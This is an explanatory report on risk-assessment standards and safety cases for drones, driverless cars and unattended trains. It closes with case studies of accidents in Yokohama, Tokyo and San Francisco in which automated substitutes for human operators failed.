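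SORA also counts only deaths among people who are not involved in the operation, and it excludes damage to critical infrastructure. The electricity company could therefore complete all ten steps without considering that its drone could hit the power line and black out the suburb. JARUS says such risks need a separate assessment with the infrastructure's owner, which in this case is also the drone operator.

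Version 2.5 was partly a response to operators and regulators who, after nearly four years of using version 2.0 in Europe, wanted clearer text and simpler procedures. JARUS stopped giving credit for an emergency response plan, which deals with the aftermath of a crash and does little to prevent one. It also moved containment ahead of the safety objectives and made the requirements easier to meet. EASA acknowledges that version 2.0 is more conservative in some cases, particularly on containment. The easier requirements are reasonable if the new ground model is accurate, but they make safety depend more on that model.

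### Europe adopts version 2.5

EASA adopted its own edition of SORA 2.5 in September 2025. It is an "acceptable means of compliance", so operators may use another method if it satisfies the law. Regulators, manufacturers and operators sent 855 comments on the draft, most about who has to supply which evidence. Some comments suggested improvements to the method itself, but the majority wanted to stay consistent with JARUS, so EASA deferred those suggestions to the work on SORA 3.0.

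EASA mainly removed the detailed cybersecurity requirements, which it considered out of proportion to the risk. It still recommends a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III. The original power-line flight, at SAIL III, is just below that threshold, but an attacker who took over its radio link could defeat several safeguards at once.

Norway accepted new applications based on SORA 2.0 until 31 March 2026, and its authorisations last two years, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). So some Norwegian operators could still be using the older method in 2028. Britain has its own version, UK SORA, which took effect on 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025).

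### The American rule for flights out of sight

In the United States, most commercial drones fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules, which dates from 2016. Someone must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. This requirement makes it hard to inspect a power line tens of kilometres long.

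In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 to replace the system of waivers and exemptions with standard rules for BVLOS flights. The proposal covers low-altitude flights that carry no people (DLA Piper, 2025). Drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites, and the FAA would approve the boundaries (Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*). The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), compared with 55 pounds under Part 107, according to the drone software company AirData. Population density would help determine which operators need a certificate, according to the training company Pilot Institute.

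The most disputed provision in the FAA's proposal would generally give drones right of way over crewed aircraft, except those broadcasting their position with a system called ADS-B (PolicyRisk, *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line of Sight*, 2026). The pilot of a helicopter without ADS-B would have to spot the drone and avoid it, whereas SORA requires the drone's operator to provide the means of avoiding other aircraft. At the closing speed in the earlier example, a pilot who first sees a 3-metre drone a kilometre away has about 11 seconds to avoid it.

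An executive order had set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule. The FAA missed it and reopened the comment period twice, according to DroneXL (2026). Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the FAA submitted the rule on 10 July 2026 to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules before publication. The text was not yet public, so it was unclear whether the rule still included the right-of-way provision. AirData said such a review can take up to 90 days and expected publication in late 2026 or 2027, with full implementation about a year later.

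## Cars without drivers: from rating hazards to arguing a safety case

Carmakers rate a car's hazards once, while designing it, because nobody can assess every trip beforehand the way a drone operator can score each flight. Under the main standard, ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, a hazard gets a lower rating if a driver could prevent harm when something breaks. Companies that build driverless cars have had to find a substitute for this reliance on a driver. Many also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use.

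### A rating that counted on the driver

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers combine each fault with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how bad the injuries could be, exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in that situation, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. C3 means avoiding the harm is difficult or impossible.

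The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D having the strictest requirements. If no rating is zero, engineers can add the three numbers, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, the carmaker's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

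Suppose a fault makes the steering pull gently to one side at motorway speed. A crash could kill someone (S3), and the car is often on motorways (E4), but a driver can easily hold the wheel straight (C1). The table shows what happens to the rating when nobody can react, and also rates the same fault in a situation the car rarely encounters.

| Situation | Who can react | Ratings | Total | Level |
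|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Driver | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Motorway | Nobody | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Rare situation | Driver | S3, E2, C1 | 6 | QM |
| Rare situation | Nobody | S3, E2, C3 | 8 | ASIL B |

Removing the driver removes a safeguard, even though the steering is no worse than before. If drivers had corrected the steering pull 99 times in 100, the fault would have to become 100 times rarer to cause no more crashes than before.

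Removing the driver can raise the safety requirements for parts that carmakers have used for years. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the loss of a front or rear camera as an ASIL B fault and the loss of the rear lights on both sides as ASIL A, and expects some systems to move to higher levels as drivers become less available to help. A driver whose rear camera fails can turn around and look. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), a driverless car built on an existing model needs a new analysis of the parts it reuses, because they must meet stricter levels than they were designed for. Most of the driving system also needs backups, so that no single fault can keep the car from reaching a fallback state.

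### Counting on other people to react

Removing the driver does not always raise controllability to C3, because somebody outside the car may be able to avoid the harm. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives the full set of hazard ratings for one example, a German truck that protects road works on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The truck follows a working vehicle at up to 12 km/h with nobody inside. Companies normally keep such ratings confidential.

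The main hazard was that the truck might cross the line into the right-hand lane. At first, this hazard required ASIL D for everything involved, including the sensors that detect the line. The team then limited the steering angle so that a faulty truck would drift into the lane instead of swerving. In an invented example, a truck travelling at 12 km/h is a metre into the lane after 0.6 seconds if it turns 30 degrees, and after 3.4 seconds if it turns 5 degrees. A car approaching at 30 metres per second covers 18 metres in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the smaller angle gives its driver a reasonable chance to brake or change lanes.

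With the steering limit in place, the team lowered line-keeping to ASIL B and assigned ASIL D to the limit. This is good engineering because a fixed limit is much easier to build and test to the highest level than a camera system that has to find painted lines in the rain.

The team's QM rating for obstacle detection is less convincing. They chose it because the people involved can generally avoid such a slow truck. But 12 km/h is faster than most people walk, and an injured motorist lying on the hard shoulder cannot get out of the way. The rating relies on bystanders to avoid a collision, although nobody has trained them or asked them to do so. The severity and controllability ratings also came purely from expert judgement, and Stolte and colleagues warn that relying on expert knowledge alone can miss scenarios. The team needed several rounds to reach agreement, even for a vehicle that does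 little more than follow another one slowly.

### The car's own fallback in place of the driver

For a driverless car with passengers, a backup system is the more obvious substitute for the driver's reaction. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) suggest rating "transferability", the car's ability to switch to its backup and reach a fallback state before a fault causes harm. The switch must not create a new hazard. A Cruise robotaxi created one in 2023 when it pulled over with an injured pedestrian underneath it.

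The proposed classes run from T0 (a seamless switch) to T3 (no workable fallback). A car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder might be classed as T1. But on a bridge without a shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which might make it T2. The company would then have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the car off such bridges.

Shinde and colleagues also want to base each class on a cautious statistical estimate instead of a raw success rate. If a car passes all 30 of its fallback tests, its engineers can be 95% confident only that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. They would need about 300 successes in a row to claim 99%. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. The group proposes the idea as a supplement to ISO 26262 but has not set pass marks for the classes, which would be the hard part to agree on.

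### When no part is broken

A driverless car can crash with every part working as designed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its software tracked the front half and ignored the back half, which the robotaxi hit. A higher Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) for the sensors or the brakes would not have prevented the crash.

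ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards of this kind, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) hazards. They arise when the designers' specification is incomplete or the technology is not good enough for the scene. The circumstance that exposes the weakness, here the articulated bus, is called a triggering condition. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the car handles them safely.

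| Scenarios | Example | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | Following an ordinary bus | Test again after software changes |
| Known and unsafe | Following an articulated bus, after a test has revealed the problem | Improve the tracking, or keep the car away from such buses |
| Unknown and unsafe | Following an articulated bus, before anyone has tried it | Search with road tests and simulations |
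| Unknown and safe | A harmless mix of traffic and weather that nobody has tested | Nothing specific, though the search will turn up some of these |

Engineers search for scenarios they don't yet know about and redesign the system to make the unsafe ones safe. They repeat both steps until they judge that the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

Deciding when to stop testing is difficult. Suppose there are 50 unknown unsafe scenarios, and a car meets each about once in a million kilometres. After a million kilometres of testing, engineers can expect to have found about 32 of them, leaving 18. A fleet that then drives a million kilometres a week would run into the remaining ones about 18 times a week. After three million kilometres of testing, two or three scenarios would remain. In reality, some scenarios are much rarer than others, so the last ones take far longer to find.

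Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object that ISO 21448 relies on engineers being able to write a complete enough specification before the cars go into service. That assumption is reasonable for a shuttle on one fixed route, but much less so for a robotaxi that serves a whole city, where the roads, vehicles and people's habits keep changing.

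### Harm that a hazard rating can miss

Koopman and Widen object more broadly to rating hazards one at a time. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks. If a car has 200 hazards and each causes one death per billion hours, every hazard may look acceptable by itself, but together they cause one death every five million hours.

The ISO definitions also focus on the vehicle's behavior, and mostly on crashes. A robotaxi that encounters a situation it cannot handle may stop where it is, which protects the passengers but can block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person, but someone can die because an ambulance was delayed, and crash statistics would not include that death.

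A driverless car must also stay within its operating envelope. A pilot judges when the weather is too bad to fly, but with no driver, the car's own system must prevent a trip from starting in unsuitable weather and respond safely if the weather changes on the way.

### How a safety case works

A safety case deals with these problems in a single argument about the whole system. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and the reasoning that connects them. Engineers break each claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

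UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases for autonomous vehicles, uses snow as an example, according to its published scope (UL, 2023). Even if a company excludes snow from its operating envelope, a car could still be on the road when unforecast snow falls. The company might claim that snow does not make the service unacceptably dangerous. The table adds invented details to this example.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
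|---|---|
| No trip starts if snow is falling or forecast | Tests of the dispatch software |
| A car caught in snow can stop in its lane | Trials on a snow-covered track |
| Unforecast snow is rare enough for the risk from these stops to be acceptable | Local weather records and an estimate of crashes per stop |

Suppose three such snowfalls happen each year and each forces 100 cars to stop. If one in 1,000 of those 300 stops leads to an injury, the company can expect 0.3 injuries a year, which it argues is acceptable.

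A sceptical reader could accept all the evidence and still reject the conclusion, because the estimate treats each stop separately. The snow stops all 100 cars at once, and together they could block snowploughs and ambulances. Real robotaxis have become stranded in groups. Koopman and Widen mention one case attributed to a mobile network overloaded by a concert away from the street where the cars stopped. Like snow, a network failure is a common cause that can affect a whole fleet. The company would have to add a claim about simultaneous stops or choose a different fallback, such as driving slowly to a side street.

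A safety case can also become wrong after everyone has approved it. If the company expands to a city with more snow, the third claim becomes false even though the reasoning hasn't changed. Wagner and Carlan therefore recommend updating the case after every change that affects safety.

### What UL 4600 requires

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020, with Koopman as a principal contributor. The third edition, from March 2023, is 291 pages long. The standard applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, and the safety case must also cover the services that support the vehicle.

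UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) does not prescribe a design or a development process. A company must keep a hazard log, but it may use any reasonable method to find the hazards. Most of the guidance is in long lists of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan compare to the question "Have you considered this?" The company has to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable. It can often do so by excluding a condition from the operating envelope, but then it has to argue that the exclusion is safe. For example, a company that excludes unpaved roads also has to deal with a paved road that has lost its markings during repairs.

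According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft that went to a vote required a claim that the car perceives its surroundings acceptably to be supported by at least the rate of missed objects and the rate of false detections. Either figure alone could mislead. For example, a detector that reports obstacles everywhere never misses one, but it would make the car brake repeatedly for no reason.

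An independent assessor checks mainly that the case is complete and that a reader can trace each claim to its support. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor need not come from outside the company, and the company need not publish the case. The assessment report states how far the company conforms to the standard but does not reveal the argument.

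After launch, the company has to monitor safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may be false. Crashes and near misses measure the risk directly, but they accumulate slowly. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Companies therefore also track early signs of risk, such as how often perception fails. Wagner and Carlan say that a violated claim may require grounding the fleet until engineers find the cause.

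UL 4600 does not settle how much risk is acceptable to society. Waymo and Cruise have mostly promoted their cars' safety by comparing them with human drivers, a test similar to the French GAMAB principle. Koopman and Widen consider this inadequate as the only criterion, partly because a good average can hide worse outcomes for some people. They point out that 11 of the 74 incidents in San Francisco occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, so the number may reflect the amount of emergency work there more than anything about the robotaxis. Whatever the cause, a citywide average would not show this concentration.

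A company can use ISO 26262 inside a UL 4600 safety case as evidence about faults, and ISO 21448 as evidence about inadequate performance. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including the data engineers use to train and test them. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a whole automated driving system, and it replaced an ISO technical report from 2020. Neither of these two newer documents is a full international standard yet.

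### The driver's other tasks

Unlike the metro standard, UL 4600 starts from the vehicle and everything that could affect its safety, and the driver's other tasks appear among its prompts. UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions the lack of an operator who can act when something fails. The scope also covers people who load, clean, inspect or repair the vehicle, including the risks they create and those they reduce. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, the 2022 edition added approaching the vehicle and getting out of it safely. A taxi driver handles this by choosing where to stop and looking for cyclists before a passenger opens the door.

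One of UL's examples is a building fire, with hoses across the street, the traffic lights out and injured people calling robotaxis to take them to hospital. The company can keep its cars away, but it still has to consider the situation and argue that the risk is acceptable.

UL 4600 is weakest where a company gives the driver's work to another person. Suppose the company relies on a remote employee to see on camera that a passenger has fainted and call an ambulance. The safety case has to identify that employee's contribution, but the standard doesn't cover how to make sure the employee is trained, alert and free to respond. It also doesn't cover the overall safety of remote driving. UL had good reasons for these limits, since the standard is already long and human performance is a separate field. But a company could conform to the standard and still have the problem from Clapham Common,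 where the person who was supposed to help was busy.

### A safeguard list or a safety case

The strongest argument for a list is that it leaves developers little room to choose the evidence. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has long criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is (confirmation bias). In the mailing-list post *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argues that following a required process avoids this bias because developers do not select what to tell the regulator. An inspector can also check a list quickly, and a list passes on lessons from experience, such as the need for protection against a broken wire, which Yokohama's driverless trains lacked.

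Leveson's argument is right about the selection of evidence, but it depends on somebody having chosen the right process. If nobody thought of articulated buses when writing a checklist, a robotaxi could pass every item and still be unsafe around them.

A safety case can cover a hazard or technology that no list includes yet. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil platforms in Britain and helped to design Australia's system, argues for this approach in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that detailed rules can work for American nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a few similar classes, but that offshore platforms differ too much in design and ownership, and the rules could never have kept up with the technology. Robotaxis pose a similar problem because companies use different sensors and can change their software far more often than anyone revises a standard.

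But a safety case can persuade its readers and still be wrong. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write one free of confirmation bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* recounts that, after a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official report criticised a "culture of paper safety", in which people had put their effort into arguing that the aircraft was safe instead of making it safe.

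Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) criticises current practice for confirmation bias, arguments written after the design is finished, and cases produced as paperwork. He recommends that engineers look for ways the system may be unsafe, while Wilkinson recommends that a competent regulator challenge the case. Wilkinson considers Nimrod a badly flawed example of a safety case. Because Leveson gave no source, he also disputes her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates.

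Accident records have not settled whether safety cases are valuable. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for their value poor. Much of it comes from interviews with people who use safety cases and from accounts of single projects. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to understate its success. They add that most other safety methods also lack good evidence, because major accidents are rare and no company will build the same system twice to compare two methods.

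UL 4600 combines the two approaches. Its list of prompts makes known hazards harder to overlook, while the argument leaves room for new designs. This seems better than either approach alone, but it lacks the safeguard that Wilkinson considers essential. The assessor may be an employee, and no regulator has to read the case. UL Standards & Engagement says companies can treat the standard as guidance without seeking certification, and names Waymo and Aurora among those that refer to it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) points out that Aurora has published its argument without the evidence for its claims. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the claims are true. The UN regulation on automated driving adopted in 2026 also relies on a safety case, but it requires the manufacturer to satisfy an approval authority.

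## Accidents in which the substitute for the operator failed, 2019 to 2025

Four failures between 2019 and 2025 show how substitutes for a human operator can go wrong in service. Two involved driverless trains, and Japan's accident investigators examined both. The other two involved robotaxis in San Francisco, and the fullest accounts of those come from the companies or from people they hired.

### Yokohama, June 2019: the wrong way out of a terminus

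At about 20:15 on 1 June 2019, an unattended five-car train leaving Shin-Sugita, a terminus on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, set off backwards and hit the buffer 24.5 metres away at about 25 km/h. Engineers had designed the buffer for a train hitting it at 10 km/h with its brakes on, and a train at 25 km/h has about six times as much energy. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were hurt, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021).

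Two wires told the motors which way to turn.

| Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Motors |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound |
| Dead | Live | Drive inbound |
| Live | Live | Do not run |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the last direction |

The outbound wire had probably been rubbing against a bare steel edge since the factory built the train. It broke during an outbound trip about an hour before the accident. Both wires were then dead, but the motors kept their last direction, which was still correct for that trip. At the far end of the line the inbound wire came on and the train returned normally. When it turned round at Shin-Sugita, both wires were dead again and the motors kept the inbound direction, towards the buffer. The train's event recorder had logged the loss of voltage an hour earlier, but the control centre received no alarm.

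Before departure, station equipment ordered the train to go outbound, and the train reported that it was set to outbound. That report came from the circuit that selects the driving desk at the front, which was working. In the original design, the report came from the motor wires. The operator and the vehicle manufacturer changed this during their design reviews because a train that overshot its stopping point would back up slightly, and the motor wires would then not match the station's order, causing false error messages. The change prevented those messages but also removed the only report of which way the motors would turn.

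The train had a function for detecting backward movement, which compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction signal on the same two wires. With both wires dead, the function had no direction signal to check the rotation against, so a single break both caused the hazard and disabled the safeguard. The maker had designed the function for a train that rolls back slowly when starting uphill.

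Overrun protection at the end of the line did not stop the train because the antenna reading its signals was still 86 millimetres short of the protected section when the train hit the buffer. The antenna was in the car that should have been leading, and it had to travel 24.586 metres to reach that section. The emergency brake came on only because the impact jolted a door open.

The Japan Transport Safety Board expects the crew of a staffed train to notice a movement like this and stop it. A crew would have had a fair chance of doing so here. The train accelerated at about 1 metre per second squared, so it covered 8 metres in the first four seconds. If a crew member had braked then, and the train had slowed at the same rate, it would have stopped after 16 metres in total, well short of the buffer. But trains on this line sometimes backed up a little to correct their position, so an attendant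 might have lost a few seconds assuming that this one was doing the same.

A member of staff would have been less help with the faulty wire, which was behind other cables in a cramped equipment room. A monthly inspection 11 days before the accident had rated the wiring "good". The circuit breaker also supplied the motor controls, and its rating was too high for a brief fault in one thin wire to trip it. The board calculated that a separate, smaller breaker would probably have tripped and stopped the train.

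### Sixty-three meetings about one design

Both parts of the faulty design had worked well elsewhere. The direction circuit came from the line's older trains, whose motor controls had no memory, so a dead wire left them unable to move. The motor controls came from ordinary trains with drivers, where the command to apply power generally cannot reach the motors without a direction command. The new trains had neither protection because they combined the older trains' direction circuit with motor controls that had a memory.

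This was the operator's first fleet replacement and the vehicle manufacturer's first design for a train of this kind. Between December 2008 and July 2010, the two companies held 32 design reviews and another 31 meetings that included the makers of individual devices. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that they still disagreed about basic points.

| Question | Vehicle manufacturer's view | The other company's view |
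|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the whole vehicle? | It fits the parts together, and each device maker answers for the safety of its own device | Operator: the vehicle manufacturer is, under the contract |
| Who led the design reviews? | The operator | Operator: the vehicle manufacturer |
| When do the motors use the remembered direction? | Only in braking | Motor control maker: in braking and in driving |
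| What is the backward detection for? | It protects the train from every unintended reverse movement | Its maker: it is a secondary function and not part of train protection |

The motor control maker also assumed that another circuit would check the direction before sending power. The device specifications arrived near the end of the design work, with no explanation of their unusual features, and the makers withheld some details as trade secrets. The reviews examined broken wires in some control circuits, but not in the one that set the direction. The manufacturer's design examination recorded "no finding" under safety.

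FMEA, the part-by-part method, is well suited to this kind of fault. An analyst filling in the row for the outbound wire would have come to the case in which both wires are dead. The motor control specification stated that the motors then keep the last direction, but not what happens if the command to apply power also arrives, so somebody would still have had to ask about that. The board says that manufacturers seldom ran analyses like this for trains sold in Japan, where designers relied on experience with earlier models.

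The board recommended that, before design begins, companies agree on who is responsible for the whole system and list the hazards, and that they verify the finished design against that list. On the repaired trains, the motors run only if exactly one direction wire is live, and the train reports its direction from those wires. The emergency brake comes on if the train moves while both wires are dead. The operator also removed the relay that let trains back up.

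In *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse*, Ishida and Yamamoto (2022) trace the accident to motor controls that followed the design of earlier trains with drivers. They warn against assuming that a driverless system is more reliable because it removes human error. Both had worked for the board, so the paper restates its findings and is not an independent check. The warning is still sound, because people also made the errors in Yokohama, years earlier in a factory and in meeting rooms, where no attendant could correct them.

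### Tokyo, October 2021: power for a derailed train

At 22:41 on 7 October 2021, an unattended train carrying 29 passengers had just left Toneri-koen station on Tokyo's Nippori-Toneri Liner when a magnitude 5.9 earthquake struck. An early warning sounded in the control centre, where a controller had to press a button to stop the trains. The brakes came on 5.4 seconds after the alarm, when the train was travelling at 49 km/h. The shaking then lifted a guide wheel over its rail, and the front wheels dropped off the concrete track at a set of points, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's report (2023). Eight passengers were hurt, mostly when the jolts threw them against seats, doors and the floor.

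In this part of the accident, a person carried out the slow step. The board estimates in its summary of the report that an automatic stop could have halted the train about 40 metres before the points. The city's transport bureau has since made the stop automatic.

The driver's absence mattered more after the train had stopped. Seismometers had cut the power along the whole line. The controllers did not know that this train had derailed, and they wanted to restore power section by section and bring each stranded train slowly to the next station.

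| Time | Control centre and equipment | On the train |
|---|---|---|
| 22:41 | Power goes off automatically | The train stops, with its front wheels off the track |
| 22:48 | A controller says the train will move to the next station | A passenger reports by intercom that someone is bleeding from the head |
| 22:53 | Controllers order the power back on | Sparks fly and smoke comes in through open windows |
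| 22:55 to 22:57 | The power fails again; a controller sends two station staff to the train | Passengers report sparks, then a car full of smoke |
| 23:13 | The two staff arrive and report the derailment | |
| 23:27 | Evacuation on foot is under way | Paramedics arrive |

The passengers already had the missing information. One could see from inside that the front car was pointing the wrong way. Another heard the announcement about restoring power and wondered whether anyone had checked for a derailment. The board's timeline shows no call in which anyone passed this on. When the smoke came in, the passengers in the front three cars moved to the back of the train, carrying the injured person.

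A driver would have felt the wheels drop, looked out of the front window and told the control centre not to restore the power. In place of a driver, controllers had a display of each train's location, cameras on the trains that showed the track, and an intercom for talking to passengers. But a location display shows only where a train is along the line, so a derailed train looks the same on it as one still on its track.

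There was also an electrical warning when the first attempt to restore power failed after one second. Three seconds later the system automatically fed the same section from the substation at the other end, and the power stayed on for more than two minutes until a fault to earth cut it. Such automatic switching is useful when a substation has failed, but after an earthquake it can restore power to damaged equipment before anyone has investigated why the first attempt failed.

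The control centre was also very busy, with three controllers on duty and eleven trains on the line, five of them between stations. Two off-duty colleagues came in to help. The emergency manual required controllers to evacuate passengers at once if inspections would take more than ten minutes, but it had no instructions for doing so.

The board recommended keeping the power off after a strong earthquake until staff have checked every train and the whole line. This would have prevented the sparks, but it would also make passengers wait longer, which matters when someone is bleeding. The train had stopped only about 170 metres from where it set off, but the two staff took 16 minutes to reach it. The Yokohama accident happened at one of that line's three staffed stations, and staff were on board within about three minutes. Keeping the power off for longer strengthens the case for placing staff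 along the line.

Ishida and Ogawa (2024), in *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake*, suggest fitting cameras inside the cars so that controllers can see injuries and direct an evacuation. The cameras would have shown the smoke but might not have shown that the wheels were off the track. A cheaper addition would be to require controllers, before restoring power, to ask passengers whether the train looks or feels as if it has left the track. Passengers can be wrong, but a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary inspection.

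The transport ministry's panel on unattended trains discussed the derailment three weeks later, at a meeting that also covered the response to the Yokohama recommendations. Tokyo's transport bureau sent the board a plan for carrying out the board's recommendations. The plan is dated 27 May 2025, more than two years after the board made the recommendations.

### San Francisco, October 2023: pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

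On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). These figures come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024), which Cruise commissioned, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

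The first collision would have been hard for anyone to avoid, but the dragging was a separate failure. Cruise's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a minor collision of that kind. This is usually sensible, because a stopped car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. A side camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her once she was under the car.

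Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Not knowing where the woman was would have given the driver a reason to stay put. Cruise's software had no equivalent of this doubt, and once it had classified the collision, it carried out the matching response.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 so that the cars would stay still after a collision like this one. More cars will remain in traffic lanes after trivial bumps as a result, but staying still is the right choice when the software cannot locate a person who was in front of the car a moment earlier, because a blocked lane is nearly always less serious than driving over someone.

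Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise had focused on the other driver's part in the accident and had not clearly told all the authorities about the dragging. The regulators had depended on Cruise for the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

### San Francisco, December 2025: dark traffic lights across a city

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights over a large area. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in the street, some long enough to hold up traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

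Waymo gave its account three days later in the post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that this is right. These requests are usually rare. During the power cut, many cars sent them at once, creating a backlog, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It did not say how many cars stalled or for how long, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

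When traffic lights are out, a taxi driver can watch the other drivers and edge across the junction, or turn off if the street ahead is jammed. A thousand taxi drivers can do this at the same time because each uses their own judgement. Waymo relied on a much smaller group of people for part of that judgement, and the power cut created demand for it in every district at once.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and would now adapt them to the service's current size. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The checks had been a reasonable safeguard for a small fleet, but the risk they created grew with the number of cars. An analysis of a single car at a dark junction would not have revealed that risk.

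### Orders, fallbacks and shared causes

The correct information existed in three of the four cases. The Yokohama train's recorder had logged the dead wire, the Tokyo passengers could see the crooked car, and Cruise's camera had filmed the woman's legs. The equipment or the controllers acted instead on indirect signs that normally matched the real state: a working circuit, a location on a screen, a category of collision. A person on board has several senses that tend to disagree when something is wrong. Designers can imitate this by checking separately whether an order was carried out, for example by measuring which way the wheels turn and comparing that with the direction the station requested. Such checks cause more false alarms, which is why Yokohama's designers gave up the better signal.

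Cruise's software and Tokyo's controllers both tried to move a vehicle to a safer place without confirming that it was safe to move. Waymo's cars stayed where they were, which was also a poor choice in a blacked-out city. No fallback state is safe everywhere, so for each one a designer should list the facts the system must confirm before using it (that the wheels are on the track, that nobody is under the car) and decide what happens if it cannot confirm one of them. ISO 26262 and the metro tables do not explicitly require such a list, though a careful safety case would contain one.

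The usual assumption that vehicles get into trouble one at a time also fails in earthquakes and power cuts. The affected vehicles then all depend on the same remote staff, much as vehicles in a mine depend on a shared positioning system. More staff would help, within limits that depend on how much one person can handle. Reducing the vehicles' need to ask for help is more effective because it works however many vehicles are affected.

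### What the statistics can tell

Investigators and journalists write about the journeys that go wrong, so the four failures show ways a substitute can fail but are almost no help in estimating how often it does. Yokohama's line had run unattended since 1994, and the 2019 accident was the first reverse run of this kind in those 25 years. One event in 25 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from once in about 4.5 years to once in nearly 1,000 years (95% confidence interval). That range is biased towards a higher rate, because the line was chosen for having had the accident.

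The most widely used worldwide figures for driverless metros measure size, not safety. UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities in its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2018), with 1,026 kilometres of route. It is encouraging that so much service has had few well-known serious accidents, but UITP's count does not compare injuries per passenger-kilometre with those on lines that have drivers. A fair comparison would be difficult because driverless lines tend to be newer and more often have platform doors, which prevent falls whether or not the train has a driver.

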